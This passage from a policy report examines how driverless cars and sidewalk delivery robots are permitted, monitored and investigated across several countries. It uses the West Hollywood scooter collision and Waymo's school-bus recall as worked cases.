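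### A mobility scooter in West Hollywood

Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter along a West Hollywood sidewalk on September 12, 2025, when a Serve robot repeatedly moved into his path. As he tried to get past, the robot cut in front of him and stopped, and his scooter ran into it. He said the scooter had malfunctioned since. His video of the encounter drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, along with death threats and accusations that he had staged the collision, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

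If any sidewalk collision was going to attract an official investigator, it was this one.

**The police.** The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department said it had no criminal investigation under way into the West Hollywood collision. The only source for this is a news aggregator, Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, but it is consistent with what happened in Tempe.

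West Hollywood could investigate. Under its *Personal Delivery Devices Pilot Program* (2022), whose terms may have changed by 2025, the city could revoke a company's permit or cut its fleet if it found a violation. Companies had to respond to an incident within 25 minutes and send the city a monthly report, but the terms set no deadline for reporting an injury. The city doesn't appear to have published any finding about Chaney's collision.

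The city also had little experience investigating incidents. WEHOonline (2024) reports that the first robots were required to have a human escort. City staff recommended dropping the escorts after a three-month pilot in which three robots covered 476 miles with no reported incidents. With so few miles, the true rate could have been as high as 6,300 incidents per million miles.

**The insurer.** The city required companies to carry at least $1 million in liability insurance per occurrence. KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) quoted Chaney as hoping for "reparation and change". Neither Chaney nor Serve appears to have said publicly whether an insurer paid anything.

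**The court.** Chaney said that he hadn't shared the video in order to sue, and no lawsuit has been reported.

Only Serve is known to have looked for the cause. The company found that software meant to predict pedestrians' movements, so that the robot could give way, had instead put the robot in Chaney's path. The robot then sensed a person close by and came to a full stop, its fail-safe state. Serve promised improvements and said it would set up an accessibility council, which Chaney had asked for.

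This was a fairly frank admission, but it leaves a basic fact in dispute. Chaney said the robot backed into him after the collision, while Serve said the robot never reversed. The robot's logs would presumably settle this, but Serve has them, and no one outside the company was responsible for requesting them.

An investigator who saw cases from several companies might also have noticed that in both Chaney's collision and the Cruise crash, a maneuver that engineers had designed as the safe response caused part of the harm. Cruise's car pulled out of traffic with a woman underneath it, and Serve's robot stopped abruptly in front of a moving scooter.

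### Who would pay for more investigators?

The main argument for independent investigators is that companies look for the fault in their own product and tend to stop once they have fixed it. They have less reason to ask whether they trained their staff badly, expanded too fast or share a weakness with a competitor. People outside the company also have no way to check the company's findings.

One objection is that there are too few investigators. The NTSB has about 400 employees, who also cover aircraft, trains, ships and pipelines. A full investigation can take specialists a year or two, and companies report hundreds of crashes a year, most too minor to justify that much work.

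The NTSB doesn't need to investigate most crashes, because one good report can apply to a whole industry. Any company that tested cars with a lone safety driver could learn from the Tempe findings. The board could choose cases by what others might learn from them as well as by how badly somebody was hurt, as it seems to have done in Santa Monica.

Sidewalk robots need a smaller investigating body. Few cities could justify hiring an engineer to examine a handful of collisions a year, but a state or a group of cities could share one. Los Angeles's $20,000 fee wouldn't cover the engineer's salary. West Hollywood's rate of $4 per robot per day would bring in $730,000 a year from a fleet of 500, enough for several investigators, but a city that spent the money this way would have less for its sidewalks.

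Investigators need evidence, so a rule on keeping it should come first. Such a rule costs very little. After any contact between a robot and a person, a company could be required to save the video, the logs and the record of who or what was in control, from a minute before the contact until the robot leaves the scene. It could give the injured person a copy of the video within a few days, with other people's faces blurred.

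Companies would object that this hands evidence to the other side in a lawsuit. The NTSB's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, because courts can use the facts its investigators gather but not the board's opinion about the cause. Perez could then have seen the robot's camera footage within a week of her fall, and an engineer could have told the city why the robot reversed, but the court couldn't have used that opinion to decide her case.

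## How do other countries permit, monitor and investigate driverless vehicles?

In Britain, Germany, Japan and China, a public authority has to approve a driverless passenger service before it starts, whereas the US federal government leaves that decision to the states. Britain and the European Union also want reports of some failures that don't lead to a crash, which NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) doesn't cover. Investigation is the least developed part of the system in all four countries. Britain has written strong powers for future inspectors but hasn't brought them into force, and Japan is still deciding which body should investigate. In Germany and China, the police are mainly responsible for investigations.

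Some of these rules have hardly been used. No company has yet run a driverless taxi service in London, for example, so the powers that British law gives officials are much clearer than how officials will use them.

### Britain: a company that answers for the driving

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorize a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally with nobody controlling or monitoring it. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The secretary has to judge safety and legality for particular places and conditions, so a car could qualify for motorways but not city centers.

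The law requires driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. That standard is stricter than the average driver used in most American comparisons, but harder to measure. The government must explain in a statement of safety principles how it will apply the standard. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit, took comments on a draft until September 9, 2026. The secretary can't authorize any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a final version.

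In the UK, every authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company listed in a public register that has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the required standard. If the car has a person in the driver's seat who may have to take over, the law protects that person from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If nobody is there to take over, the law provides for a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey.

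This would usefully split responsibility in an event like San Francisco's power outage. The entity would have to explain why the cars stopped at dark traffic signals, and the operator why a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

The secretary can suspend an authorization, or limit it to fewer places or conditions, after the vehicle commits a single traffic infraction. The secretary can also suspend it temporarily while officials investigate a suspected infraction. California, by comparison, sets no number of police notices at which it restricts a permit.

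The Act makes it a crime for a company to give the government misleading safety information or to fail to hand over information that the rules require. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a type of dangerous incident, and an incident of that type then kills or seriously injures someone. The government can make a company nominate a person to be responsible for its information, and that person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions.

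Cruise showed officials a genuine video that ended before its car dragged a pedestrian. Showing that video would fit the word "misleading" better than it fit California's rule against misrepresenting information. The 14-year offense probably wouldn't have applied, because the pedestrian was injured before Cruise left the dragging out. It could have applied if Cruise had concealed the fault and another of its cars had then dragged someone.

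None of these provisions is in force yet. The government plans to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, and it still has to write many of the detailed rules.

### What a company can do in Britain now

A company that keeps a driver in the car can test on public roads without a special permit. Connick (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from a transport official to the London Assembly, explains that a code of practice for these trials calls for a safety case and data recording. The code isn't legally binding, but a court may take it into account after an incident.

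A vehicle needs several approvals to operate without a driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). It normally needs ordinary type or individual approval. It also needs a special order from the Vehicle Certification Agency, because without one it would break existing rules, including a ban on leaving a motor vehicle unattended. The transport secretary must then list it as capable of driving itself. If it will carry passengers as a taxi or bus does, the company also needs a permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency.

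Officials audit the company's safety processes, review its safety case, and check its evidence with their own tests on the road, on a track and in simulation. This review is more active than California's, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can choose to ask outside experts for help. Remote staff in the British pilots may only advise the automated driving system (ADS), so a company couldn't rely on a remote driver to steer a stuck car away.

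The reporting duties come as conditions of the special order:

- a first notice within 24 hours of learning of an occurrence
- a report within 30 days
- regular reports, at intervals that the department sets for each pilot

The department decides which occurrences must be reported when it issues each order, and it has said they will include collisions and traffic infractions. Running a red light without hitting anything would therefore be reportable, which it isn't under the SGO. But the company can only report infractions it notices. If a car's software mistakes a red light for green, its log may show no error, so the company would need to check the video or hear about it from somebody else. A company that doesn't report can lose its special order.

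Britain's passenger permit became available on May 15, 2026. Permits can last up to five years, but the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) says the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months. Some respondents to its consultation wanted permits of a year at most because the technology changes quickly. Short permits are a stronger check than California's deployment permits, which have no end date, because a company has to show a record from British roads to renew.

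### Who decides in London

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026, with 15 cars. The cars are legally ordinary private hire vehicles, and each has a licensed driver in the front seat who is legally responsible for the whole journey. The companies didn't use the new permit for driverless taxis. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process, according to The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May* (2026).

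A crash by a Wayve car would go through the existing system for human drivers, and the 24-hour notices for driverless pilots wouldn't apply. There is a practical case for starting with supervised trips, since they produce evidence that a later application will need, but the public has no guarantee of seeing it.

Cities have more say under the new permit than they do in California. The national agency can't grant a permit for a taxi-like service unless each local taxi licensing authority agrees, so Transport for London (TfL), the licensing authority in London, effectively has a veto. San Francisco could only send its objections to the state.

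The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the government should go further and let TfL issue the permits, as it does for human taxi drivers. The committee doubts that safety results from US cities will carry over to London's streets, and notes that the cars on trial aren't wheelchair accessible. Connick defends the national system, arguing that safety standards should be consistent and that few bodies have the expertise to apply them. That is a good argument for checking the software nationally, but it's less persuasive on where the cars should stop or how many a street can take, because TfL knows far more about both.

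TfL's consent would cover some of these local questions, but as of October 2026 TfL had not published guidance on how it would decide, or said when it would publish any.

### Inspectors who can't assign blame

In the same Act, the UK Parliament required the transport secretary to appoint inspectors of automated vehicle incidents. Under the Act, their job is to find causes and reduce risk, not "to establish blame or liability". They resemble the investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), but they cover only automated vehicles and can investigate a wider range of events.

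An inspector can investigate anything that could cause damage, even if it caused none. A robotaxi that drove past a stopped school bus would qualify. Inspectors can order a company to hand over data and leave evidence undisturbed. With a warrant they can search a building, use its computers and seize what they find, and in urgent cases they can enter without one. They can require the police to let them interview a witness first, even if that person is a suspect. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to two years in prison.

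These powers would have been useful in West Hollywood, where a man on a mobility scooter and the robot company disagreed about whether the robot had reversed into him. An inspector could have demanded the logs. But British inspectors will cover only authorized vehicles and the roads they use, so a sidewalk robot would probably be outside their remit.

The Act leaves some important choices to later regulations, such as whether inspectors must publish their reports and whether courts can use them. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence on the detailed rules, includes a section on incident investigation. Until the inspectors start work, the police will handle any crash in a driverless pilot, and the company is supposed to give its data to the two agencies that approved the service. Those agencies would then be examining a vehicle they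 had judged safe, the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove when it made the NTSB independent.

### Germany: approve the vehicle, then the area

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow Level 4 vehicles in regular service. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, and an authority in the state concerned then approves the operating area, meaning the roads where the vehicle may run. A company that wants to serve a second city needs approval for that city's roads but doesn't need a new approval for the vehicle.

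The law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve maneuvers that it proposes. For example, if a broken-down truck blocks the lane and the only way around it crosses a solid line, the vehicle stops and proposes going around. The supervisor reviews the information it sends and approves or rejects the maneuver. If the supervisor approves, the vehicle does the driving. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. If the radio link fails, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition on its own.

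This gives one identifiable person the task that remote staff at Waymo and Cruise perform under company procedures. It doesn't guarantee a quick answer. If every traffic light in a district failed, hundreds of vehicles might request approval at once, and the law can't ensure that enough supervisors would be available to respond.

Germany's rules on data are among the most useful anywhere. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, has to store data when:

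- the supervisor intervenes
- there is an accident or a near miss
- the vehicle makes an unplanned lane change or swerves
- something disrupts its operation

The data include position, speed, the software's status, weather, the quality of the radio link and any commands sent from outside. The KBA can demand them, and an injured person can ask the keeper for data needed for a legal claim. An equivalent rule for sidewalk robots would have spared Trudy Perez, the parking attendant in Tempe, a long wait for the robot's logs.

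But the rule mainly requires the company to store records. The record of a near miss stays on the company's computers unless an official has some reason to ask for it and does so. The KBA doesn't appear to publish these records or say how often it requests them, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has learned much from them.

Germany has federal investigators for air, rail and marine accidents but no equivalent for roads. After a crash, the police and prosecutors look for an offense, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can look for a defect in the vehicle.

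### What manufacturers owe the EU

A manufacturer can instead get its vehicle approved under EU law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out how one member state's authority can approve an automated driving system for sale across the EU. It covers vehicles that work in a set area, run between fixed points, or park themselves. Each country still decides where and how the vehicles may operate, so vehicles in Germany still need an approved operating area.

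The 2022 rule was written for small production runs, which for passenger cars means 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The European Commission planned to adopt requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. In March, the European Commission (2026) signed an amendment that also requires the manufacturer to make arrangements with the suppliers and service providers involved in running its ADS, so that its safety management covers them. This matters for robotaxis because one company may build the software while another answers phone calls.

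Manufacturers must report both critical and non-critical occurrences, according to the UK government's summary of the rule for British lawmakers. A critical occurrence is a collision, with the system on, in which someone needs medical attention, an air bag deploys, or the damage is above a certain level. Manufacturers must notify the authorities of these without delay, and have a month to report other listed problems that they need to fix. They must also send a yearly report showing whether the system performs on the road as it did in the approval tests.

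The EU definition would include an injured person who sees a family doctor. In the United States, a passenger who saw a family doctor for a sore neck might not appear in any federal report. The EU rule also covers failures that don't lead to a crash, such as a vehicle failing to reach a minimal risk condition when it should. Its deadline, "without delay", is vaguer than NHTSA's five days. The reports go to officials, and neither the Commission nor the national authorities appear to publish them in a form like NHTSA's monthly files.

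The rule also leaves room for interpretation, and the Commission's own researchers have written a guide to it, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024). Many national authorities apply the rule, so the same near miss could easily be reportable in one country but not in another.

### Japan: a permit from the police side

Japan regulates driverless vehicles through two laws, one for the vehicle and one for its use on the road. *Autonomous Vehicles An Overview of the Current Situation in Japan* (2025), a guide by the law firm City-Yuwa, explains that the vehicle law defines "autonomous driving equipment" and sets safety standards for it. The transport ministry approves the equipment and the conditions in which it may operate.

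Since April 2023, Japan's traffic law has allowed Level 4 operation with a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police and also receives companies' notices about sidewalk robots. The company submits a plan for the service, and the commission must consult the transport ministry and the mayor of each municipality on the route before deciding. Unlike in London, local leaders cannot veto the permit.

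The company must appoint a person to oversee the vehicles, either on board or from a remote center. If there's an accident, the remote supervisor has to call the fire service where needed, send someone to the scene and report to the police. Requiring the supervisor to send someone is a good rule, because there is nobody in an empty car to help the injured or show a police officer what happened, and a worker in another city can do only some of this by phone.

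In October 2023, a slow driverless cart run by the first service in Japan to receive a Level 4 permit bumped into a parked bicycle in the town of Eiheiji. No one was hurt, but the service stopped until March 2024. The cause was recognition software trained on too few images of riderless bicycles. A US company could have kept operating after a similar collision, though the SGO would have required it to include the collision in a monthly report if the bicycle was damaged.

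A single cart in one town can stop running for months without much harm to anyone except its passengers. A large robotaxi company would resist a suspension that long, and Japan hasn't had to decide how it would deal with such a company.

The least settled part of Japan's system is who officially investigates accidents. An expert committee has been able to study automated-vehicle accidents since 2020, but it depends on the cooperation of those involved. The police conduct criminal inquiries. In January 2024 a government working group took up accident investigation and information sharing, according to the Digital Agency's *Sub-Working Group on Social Rules for automated driving vehicles* (2024). One option is to give the work to the Japan Transport Safety Board, which already investigates aircraft, train and ship accidents. The government aims to reach a conclusion by around March 2027 and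 then submit a bill if needed, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that follows the reforms. The review covers vehicles at Level 3 and above, including privately owned ones.

### China: the city is the regulator

Three Chinese ministries issued national rules for testing in 2021, but cities give permission and write much of the detail. Chinese police had issued 16,000 test licenses by August 2024, according to China Daily, and about 32,000 kilometers of road were open for testing.

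Beijing's own regulation took effect on April 1, 2025, and covers vehicles with Level 3 automation and above, Xinhua's *Beijing Passes Regulations to Support, Govern Autonomous Driving Technologies* (2025) reported. Much as in California, a company must complete several stages, in this case road tests, a demonstration stage and a safety evaluation, before it can apply to run a pilot service. China Justice Observer explains that pilot services must have safety staff and people monitoring from a control platform, who step in during emergencies and help the authorities handle accidents. Beijing can penalize companies that test without approval or fail to appoint qualified staff, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

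The national testing rules require a company to report a crash to the local authorities within 24 hours if it kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages a vehicle. The company must then submit a written analysis within five working days of the police deciding who was responsible. The car must keep at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash, three times as long as California requires. The extra minute could be valuable when a fault develops slowly, such as when a car misjudges an entire junction.

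In China, the analysis comes after the police have assigned fault, which could push a company toward defending itself. However, the police decision also gives officials an independent account to compare with the company's. British inspectors are to look for causes without regard to fault.

Liability for a crash when nobody is driving depends on the city. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation makes the vehicle's owner or manager liable, and lets them recover damages from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Beijing deferred its decision on liability, according to MLex's *Chinese capital expands autonomous vehicle use, defers liability decision* (2025).

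China has started giving national approval to some private cars. Yicai Global's *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* describes permits for two Level 3 models, one of them meant for a Beijing airport expressway. Earlier permits allowed only testing on designated roads. These cars still need a driver who can take over.

Very little of the accident reporting is public. In July 2024, one of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis hit a pedestrian in Wuhan. Baidu said that the car had started on a green light, that the pedestrian was crossing against the signal, and that the contact was minor. The police were involved but don't appear to have published a finding, so Baidu's account is still the main one.

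That may well be what happened. But a robotaxi that starts on a green light and drives into someone already in the road has a problem, whoever has the right of way. Outsiders can't tell whether it detected the person. The 90 seconds of data should show this, but nobody outside the company and the authorities can say whether an official looked at the data.

Beijing's demonstration zone had given test permits to 33 companies, whose nearly 900 vehicles had covered more than 32 million kilometers (20 million miles) in automated mode. Neither Beijing's published figures nor NHTSA's can be used to calculate a crash rate, because Beijing's leave out crashes and NHTSA's leave out miles driven.

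### One rule from Geneva

Carmakers that sell in all these countries have wanted a common rule for years. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving systems (ADS), according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the work took about ten years.

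There are two regulations because countries approve cars in different ways. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and accept each other's approvals, such as Britain, Japan and the EU's members. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, was written so that countries such as the United States, Canada and China could use it too. A country that votes for a Global Technical Regulation has to consider putting it into national law but can decide not to.

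Most vehicle rules set pass-or-fail tests, such as requiring a car to stop within a certain distance from a given speed. No track test can cover everything a driverless car may meet, so the regulations for driverless cars depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its record on the road. Japan's delegate made this point to the forum in March, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

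Before sale, the manufacturer argues in its safety case that the system can handle particular hazards. After sale, it must monitor how the fleet performs and report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The rules call this in-service monitoring and reporting. The authority can then compare the fleet's record on the road with the safety case. The vehicles must also store safety data, which officials can use to check the reports.

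Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. If Waymo had argued in a safety case that its cars could recognize a closed lane, those entries would be evidence that the argument was wrong, even though nobody had crashed. A system built on safety cases should require the company to report the entries and explain what it got wrong.

This depends on how strictly officials apply the duty. The experts were still drafting their guidance on in-service reporting in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and it's unclear whether they have finished. A loose definition of a "significant" occurrence could give companies the same discretion that weakened California's disengagement reports.

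Regulation 185 was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. A new UN regulation of this type normally takes effect about six months after the UN notifies the countries involved, unless more than a fifth of them object, so it will probably take effect in early 2027. The Global Technical Regulation has no effect in the United States or China until their governments adopt it. Britain's pilot guidance, published in March, already uses the draft's list of reportable occurrences as a starting point and applies the 24-hour and 30-day deadlines.

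The UN rules on automated driving will change. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the world federation of motoring clubs, calls them a beginning and warns against treating them as final proof that the technology works. Even basic definitions, such as that of a road user, are still open. In May, an organization called Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to revisit the proposal in July.

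Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some small four-wheeled vehicles, but not delivery robots (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The experts who checked the older vehicle rules for gaps concluded that the robots might need their own category later, if governments and companies ask for one (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### The regimes compared

The two British rows show the pilots under way now and the full Act, which should follow in the second half of 2027.

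| Regime | Who permits | What companies must report, and when | Who investigates | Practice as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, pilots | Two national agencies and the transport secretary; local taxi or bus authority must consent to passenger services | Collisions, traffic infractions and others set case by case: notice in 24 hours, report in 30 days, regular summaries | Police; the agencies receive the company's data | No operator past the first permit stage in London |
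| Britain, full Act | Transport secretary, with licensed operators | Rules not yet written | Statutory inspectors for causes; police for offenses | Not in force |
| Germany and EU | KBA or another EU authority for the vehicle; state authority for the area | Critical occurrences without delay, others to be fixed within a month, yearly report (EU-approved vehicles); near-miss data stored for the KBA | Police and prosecutors; KBA for defects | Reports and stored data not published |
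| Japan | Transport ministry for the vehicle; prefecture's public safety commission for the service | Accidents to the police at once | Police; expert committee without compulsory powers | One small service stopped for over four months after a minor contact; new investigator under review |
| China | City authorities, under national testing rules | Serious crashes in 24 hours; analysis within five working days of the police decision | Traffic police | Large fleets, few public findings |
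| California | DMV; Public Utilities Commission for fares | Stuck robotaxis and miles every quarter; copies of federal crash reports; police notices within 72 hours | DMV and police | Freeway ban on Waymo, November 2026; new data not yet public |
| US federal | No operating permit | Crashes within five days or monthly, depending on severity | NHTSA for defects; NTSB for causes | Monthly public data since 2021, without miles |

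## How do incident reports change designs and standards?

In November 2025, Waymo finished updating the software in more than 3,000 cars so that they would stay stopped for school buses. A year later, NHTSA found that most of the violations it had identified came after that update. A company can change its whole fleet within days of an incident, but outsiders may have no way to tell whether the change worked, and its competitors may learn nothing from it. Investigators' recommendations and industry standards can reach every company, but they take years and are usually voluntary.

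### From an incident to a changed machine

An incident can lead to a changed machine by six routes. The times below come from real cases where there are any.

| Route | Who has to act | How fast | What competitors learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own fix | The company | Same evening (Pony.ai) to eight weeks (Waymo and school buses) | Nothing, unless a recall follows |
| Recall | The company, sometimes because NHTSA asks | Eleven weeks after the first known event (Waymo and school buses); about four months (Pony.ai) | A short public account of the cause |
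| Permit condition | A state agency or city | Six days (Waymo's freeway ban) | What the regulator objected to, but often not the cause |
| NTSB recommendation | Whoever the board addresses, but they can refuse | 20 months (the Uber crash in Tempe) | The causes in detail |
| Federal vehicle rule | NHTSA, then every manufacturer | Years | What they must now do |
| Voluntary standard | A committee, then any company that chooses to follow it | Years | Good practice, usually without the incident behind it |

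When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sees an immediate danger, it can issue urgent recommendations before its investigation ends. It gives recipients 30 days to respond.

Incident reports can change sidewalk robots in fewer ways than they can change autonomous cars. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026) describes Avride's August 2026 recall of its automated driving system (ADS), whose software could make a vehicle move unexpectedly. Avride also made the delivery robot that kept bumping into a pedestrian in Philadelphia, but NHTSA has no recall process for that robot. A city can change the permit, as Los Angeles can when it sets speed limits from collision data, or the company can fix the robot on its own.

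### The car that thought it was in the way

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the other side.

NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry on October 17. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no reports from the manufacturer. Waymo hadn't broken any reporting rule, because the Standing General Order (SGO) covers only crashes. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA concluded that they had very probably done the same thing before.

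The Austin school district's buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. The district released video of 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between August 19 and November 14, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, Claims Journal reported.

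Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. On August 20 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users were about to do. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

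The fault came from combining two parts of this design that each make sense alone. A robotaxi should not block a city bus, and better predictions normally make a car safer. But at a stopped school bus, the law requires the car to stay stopped, even if it is in the way.

Waymo's engineers noticed in October that its cars were passing school buses more often, and found the cause. On October 30 an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it on all the affected cars between November 5 and 17.

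The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating during school pickup and drop-off hours until it could be sure the cars were safe, but Waymo refused. On November 24, NHTSA's defect office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On December 3, NHTSA sent the company a long list of formal questions.

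Waymo's safety board had decided on a recall the day before, after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company announced the recall on December 5, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said Waymo had "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

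The recall put the cause on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check later. It didn't change any car, because all 3,067 already had the new software.

### "No" from Michigan

Five of the 19 Austin violations came after November 5, when Waymo told the district it had dealt with the problem, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because they all happened by November 14, before Waymo had finished installing it. Some or all of those cars may have been running the old software.

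Violations after the December test are harder to excuse. Waymo brought two cars to that four-hour test with seven of the district's buses, from different manufacturers. An Austin official told School Transportation News that the cars committed two or three more violations afterward.

At 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the opposite side of East Oltorf Street. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

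Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally while it was loading, but that does little to excuse Waymo, since its cars are supposed to obey the law even when other drivers don't. The software had correctly stopped the car and requested help, but the help it received was wrong.

The NTSB had been following the incidents and opened an investigation later in January. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that the district had counted about two dozen violations by then, none involving a collision. Peña said Waymo was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. On March 25 another Waymo passed an Austin bus as children were getting on, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

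Texas had little power to intervene during this period. Companies there didn't need state authorization until May 28, 2026, so the state had no permit to restrict. The district could fine Waymo and ask it to stop, but couldn't force it to. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could now bar a company's cars from certain streets at certain hours, which is close to what the district wanted.

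On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original inquiry and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo said it had greatly improved how its cars behave near school buses and had received no citations since March. The query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

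### How to tell whether a fix worked

Carmakers traditionally report the share of recalled cars that have been repaired. This is a sensible measure for a faulty air bag, because replacing it with one of a proven design solves the problem. Waymo could report 100 percent on the day it filed the recall, which showed that the cars had the new software but not that the software worked.

The definition of the defect matters too. Waymo defined it by its cause, a car wrongly deciding that it was blocking a priority vehicle. On January 12 the car passed the bus because a person gave it bad information, so Waymo could argue that its remedy worked and that this was a separate problem, even though the danger to a child stepping off the curb is the same.

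NHTSA had avoided this problem in its December 3 letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), by asking about every case of a Waymo passing a school bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason. It also asked what part remote workers played in deciding whether a car could go, and how Waymo changes the screens and prompts they use. The Michigan worker made the mistake less than six weeks later. A recall should be judged by whether it stops the behavior that endangered people, and the cause should be recorded separately so that engineers know what to repair.

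Most of the incidents came after the fix, but without the exact share, this doesn't show whether the fix reduced the weekly rate. The faulty software was in wide use from mid-September, about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If the incidents continued until the end of March, the period after the fix lasted about 19 weeks. At a constant weekly rate, 68 percent of the incidents would then have come after the fix. A share of 51 percent would mean that the rate fell by about half, and a share of 90 percent would mean that it more than quadrupled.

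NHTSA marked the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the actual numbers. The public counts also differ. The district documented 19 violations by mid-November 2025, Waymo's recall report linked 12 citations to the defect, and NHTSA's summary of the recall query lists eight citations from Austin.

Even halving the rate would be a poor result for a remedy that was supposed to stop the behavior. But weeks are a crude measure of exposure, because the number of cars changes and schools close for holidays. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which would let it calculate violations per encounter before and after the fix and compare Waymo with human drivers. Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers (Koopman,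 in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Waymo maintains that its record is better than theirs. Neither has published encounter data that would settle the question.

Suppose a fleet wrongly passed one in every 1,000 stopped school buses it met before a fix, and the company wants to show that the rate is now below one in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for deaths per mile, it needs about 30,000 consecutive encounters without a violation. If the fleet meets 500 stopped buses each school day, that takes 60 school days, or about three months. The company can install a fix in a weekend, but it would need months to confirm that the fix works, and one violation would extend the wait.

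During those months, the company can keep its cars away from the hazard. Waymo did this with flooded roads in 2026, after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for deep water on faster roads. NHTSA recorded that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, before it had a final remedy. The agency told Waymo to file an amended report describing that remedy. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the construction-zone fault, but the fault recurred after the cars returned.

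Similarly, the cars could have stayed off the district's school bus routes at pickup times, or carried a safety driver during those hours. Koopman also suggested using the online apps that track school buses to avoid them. With any of these measures, Waymo would have given fewer rides, but only for a few hours a day in one city.

### One wrong number

Pony.ai's recall of three vehicles after a 2021 crash shows how simple a software recall can be. One of the ten Hyundais the company was testing crashed on October 28 after a right turn in Fremont, California, with no safety driver aboard, according to IoT World Today's *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software*. Nobody was hurt.

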